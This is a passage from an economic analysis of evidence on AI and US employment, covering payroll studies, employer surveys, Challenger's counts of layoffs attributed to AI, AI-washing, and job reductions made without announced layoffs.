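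The size of the effect also suggests selection. At $33.67 per employee per month, a firm with 100 employees would spend about $40,000 a year on AI. Ten extra employees on $60,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, fifteen times as much. AI could still have caused the hiring if it brought in enough new business to pay for it, but for most firms that seems a lot to expect from so little spending. It seems more plausible that companies with money to spend and plans to expand buy more of everything, including AI. The contrast between heavy and light spenders fits both explanations.

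Even if AI did make the adopters grow, total employment could fall, because they may take business from competitors. Suppose two rival firms have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110, while the other shrinks to 80. The adopter's employment growth is 30 percentage points higher than its rival's, but the two firms together have lost 10 jobs. Studies that compare adopters with their competitors cannot rule this out.

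Some of the people who lose work to AI may not be employees of the firms that adopt it. Stevens (2026) reports in *Payrolls to Prompts* that firms have used AI to replace some of the work they used to buy from online freelancers. If a company stops paying a freelance illustrator and hires a salesperson, its employee count rises by one, even though one person has gained work and another has lost it.

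The entry-level result also conflicts with that of Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found a sharp fall in junior employment at firms that had advertised for AI specialists. Firms that recruit such specialists may be reorganising their work around AI, whereas buying subscriptions may just give staff another tool. Ramp's clients are also an unusual sample, because growing technology firms need junior staff in a way that a bank with 20,000 employees may not. The selection problem affects both studies, possibly biasing them in opposite directions, so neither settles how adoption affects junior staff.

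Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber, writing for the Federal Reserve Board in March 2026, looked at firms' job advertisements. According to SIEPR's summary, they found no evidence that adopting AI had reduced the number of advertisements. Advertisements usually fall before employment does, so one would expect them to show early signs of displacement. But a firm can shut out beginners by asking for more experience while advertising the same number of jobs.

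These studies make it hard to argue that companies typically buy AI and then dismiss staff. If this were the usual pattern, heavy spenders on AI would be shrinking, even allowing for a good deal of selection in which firms invest. A minority of adopters may still be replacing people without this showing in the average.

### What employers report

Surveys that ask managers directly avoid some of these problems. In the Census survey, only 5 percent of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and equal numbers report gains and losses. That is reassuring, but the survey counts firms, not jobs. If an insurer cuts 500 posts because of AI and a design studio adds one, the survey records one firm with a loss and one with a gain.

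In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 80 percent of executives said that their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56 percent of companies said they were getting "nothing out of" AI. These companies are unlikely to have replaced many people with it.

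On average, executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey expect AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent and reduce headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. The same reduction across the whole economy would be about 2 million jobs, or 55,000 a month. Even if nobody who lost one of those jobs found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only a little over one percentage point.

The two forecasts together show how much extra business the executives expect:

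1.0225 × 0.988 ≈ 1.010

The surveyed executives expected AI to raise output by about 1 percent and productivity by more than twice that. In Bessen's formula, this corresponds to a demand elasticity of about 0.46, low enough for productivity growth to reduce employment. The figure is only illustrative, since the executives were surely not thinking about elasticities. They may also have overestimated the job losses. Respondents to McKinsey's survey were more than twice as likely to predict an AI-related cut as to report one a year later. An error of the same proportion here would reduce the expected fall in headcount from 1.2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

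Brookings warns about research that relies on companies' own statements, because managers who are constantly asked how they use AI to save money have a reason to credit it with decisions they would have made anyway. More data will not fix this bias. The pressure to credit AI is weaker in an anonymous survey, where an answer can't raise the company's share price, and much stronger when a company announces layoffs.

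### How Challenger counts cuts attributed to AI

The most widely quoted numbers on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. AI has been a separate category since 2023. HR Dive reports that the firm's researchers use public statements and government filings, and CME Group (2026) mentions mass-layoff data from state labour departments.

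Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists each job cut under a single reason, and the counts for its 24 reasons, including AI, add up exactly to the total. If a company blames weak sales, high costs and AI in the same statement, its cuts therefore go into one category, and its wording may decide which.

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
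| 2023 and 2024 together | 1,483,035 | 16,989 | 1% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The 2025 count of AI cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). For 2026, total cuts come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), and cuts attributed to AI come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The figure for 2023 and 2024 is Challenger's running total since 2023 (214,218) minus the AI cuts for 2025 and 2026.

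AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell and partly because the number attributed to AI more than doubled. Total announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 41 percent lower than a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, which announced almost 300,000 cuts in that period of 2025 and fewer than 24,000 in 2026.

These totals are much smaller than the official layoff count. US employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026, while the cuts Challenger recorded averaged 63,000 a month, about 4 percent of that. Cuts attributed to AI averaged 13,000 a month, or 0.8 percent of the official count. Most of the other 96 percent were made by restaurants, builders, shops and other employers that don't announce layoffs publicly. AI's 21 percent share of announced cuts can't be assumed to hold for these layoffs, because announcements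 come mainly from large companies, and technology firms made 26 percent of the announced cuts in 2026.

Challenger's report counts planned layoffs. CME Group cautions that it does not separate those that will happen soon from those further off, and some never happen. In November 2026 the household goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, naming AI among the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most of any industry. If Challenger counted Procter & Gamble's plan in full, the November total includes people who will still have their jobs in 2029.

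The monthly figures vary too much to measure what AI can do, because they depend on when a few large companies publish their plans. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. In early December, 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported November's 71 percent jump in announced cuts alongside 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits, the lowest since 1969.

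The reasons employers give for job cuts can change faster than the actual reasons. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology such as automation, but only 75 of these explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some cuts labelled "technological update" were due to AI. In the first half of 2026, employers attributed 101,743 cuts to AI and only 1,353 to "technological update".

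Cuts attributed to AI alone rose by a factor of about 1,400. The two categories combined rose from 20,000 to 103,000, a factor of five. The second comparison is much more sensible, but even it may include cuts for which companies would have given a third reason in 2025, such as restructuring.

### AI-washing

AI-washing means blaming AI for layoffs that a company is making for other reasons. The usual argument that companies do this is that investors would rather hear that AI has made a company more efficient than that its chief executive hired too many people in 2021. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, told Rogelberg that no executive would stand up and announce, "I totally mismanaged the macroeconomic situation". The consultancy Oxford Economics suspected in January 2026 that some firms were trying "to dress up layoffs as a good news story".

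People who sell or invest in AI have made the same accusation. SIEPR cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that technology companies were AI-washing their layoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies he considers 75 percent overstaffed. Neither man is neutral, since both would prefer the public not to associate AI with unemployment.

Outsiders struggle to judge whether AI explains a particular company's layoffs. For example, Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, used AI as a rationale for laying off 40 percent of the staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Checking this would require knowing which tasks the dismissed people did, whether AI does them now, and how many of the jobs Block would have cut anyway. Companies rarely publish any of this. Human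 Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests a rough test. If a company can't name the work its plan redesigns, the plan looks like ordinary cost cutting.

Companies do not always exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, bringing its total since October to more than 30,000, while pushing hard into AI. It gave bureaucracy as the reason. Some readers assumed AI was the real cause. Gimbel's group at Yale found no sign that AI was causing job losses across the economy, but its data can't show why a single company cut jobs. Amazon may have been telling the truth, or it may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with its remaining staff.

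A company can also cut staff to pay for AI without using AI to do their work. If it dismisses 1,000 engineers who cost $200,000 each, it saves $200 million a year, which it can spend on computing. In April 2026, Andy Challenger said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) that the money for eliminated jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. SIEPR lists freeing up cash for AI investment and reversing pandemic hiring among the likely motives for layoffs.

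Job cuts made to pay for AI investment would probably stop if the investment boom ended, while cuts at companies where AI does the work would continue and spread to competitors. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which kind of cut is happening, but Challenger's AI category combines the two and also includes layoffs made for other reasons and blamed on AI.

The evidence for AI-washing is therefore plausible but indirect. It consists of motives, opinions and a sudden change in how the label is used, and nobody has yet worked out what share of the 142,393 cuts would have happened without AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that mass replacement of workers by AI does not show up in labour data. That is evidence against large losses, but AI could be causing 13,000 cuts a month without the effect being visible in national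 statistics. Even in May, when the count of AI cuts was at its highest for the year, Andy Challenger said that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted", according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026).

November's announcements are harder to attribute to a fashion for blaming AI, because they came from older industries. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate, one of the largest insurers, cited AI as a factor. Insurance work consists largely of reading documents and answering customers, which language models do well. Procter & Gamble's cuts are in product supply, where "automation" may mean robots and conveyor belts that have little to do with generative AI.

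### Jobs that go without an announcement

Challenger's count can also be too low. The law requires employers to announce mass layoffs, but not decisions to leave vacancies unfilled. If an insurer uses AI to avoid replacing claims handlers who leave, neither Challenger nor the official layoff figures record a cut, because the insurer has dismissed nobody and filed nothing with the state.

According to a report cited by SIEPR, human resources executives see more merging of roles and avoided hiring than layoffs in jobs where AI can automate many tasks. This fits the drop in hiring that the payroll studies found among young people. Those studies don't show why hiring fell, and Challenger, which records employers' reasons for layoffs, doesn't count avoided hires.

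Companies that announce their plans may not need many layoffs either. To shrink its workforce by 20 to 30 percent between late 2026 and the end of 2030, Procter & Gamble would have to cut about 5 to 8 percent of the original jobs each year. If a tenth of its staff leave each year anyway, it could do this without dismissing anyone. A count of AI job cuts would still include thousands of jobs at a company that published such a target, but would miss the same reduction at a rival that didn't announce it.

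Unannounced job losses from AI could easily outnumber the announced ones. If the executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed are right, employers will shed about 55,000 jobs a month because of AI over three years. Announcements at the average monthly rate of 2026 would cover about a quarter of those losses, even if AI caused every cut attributed to it.
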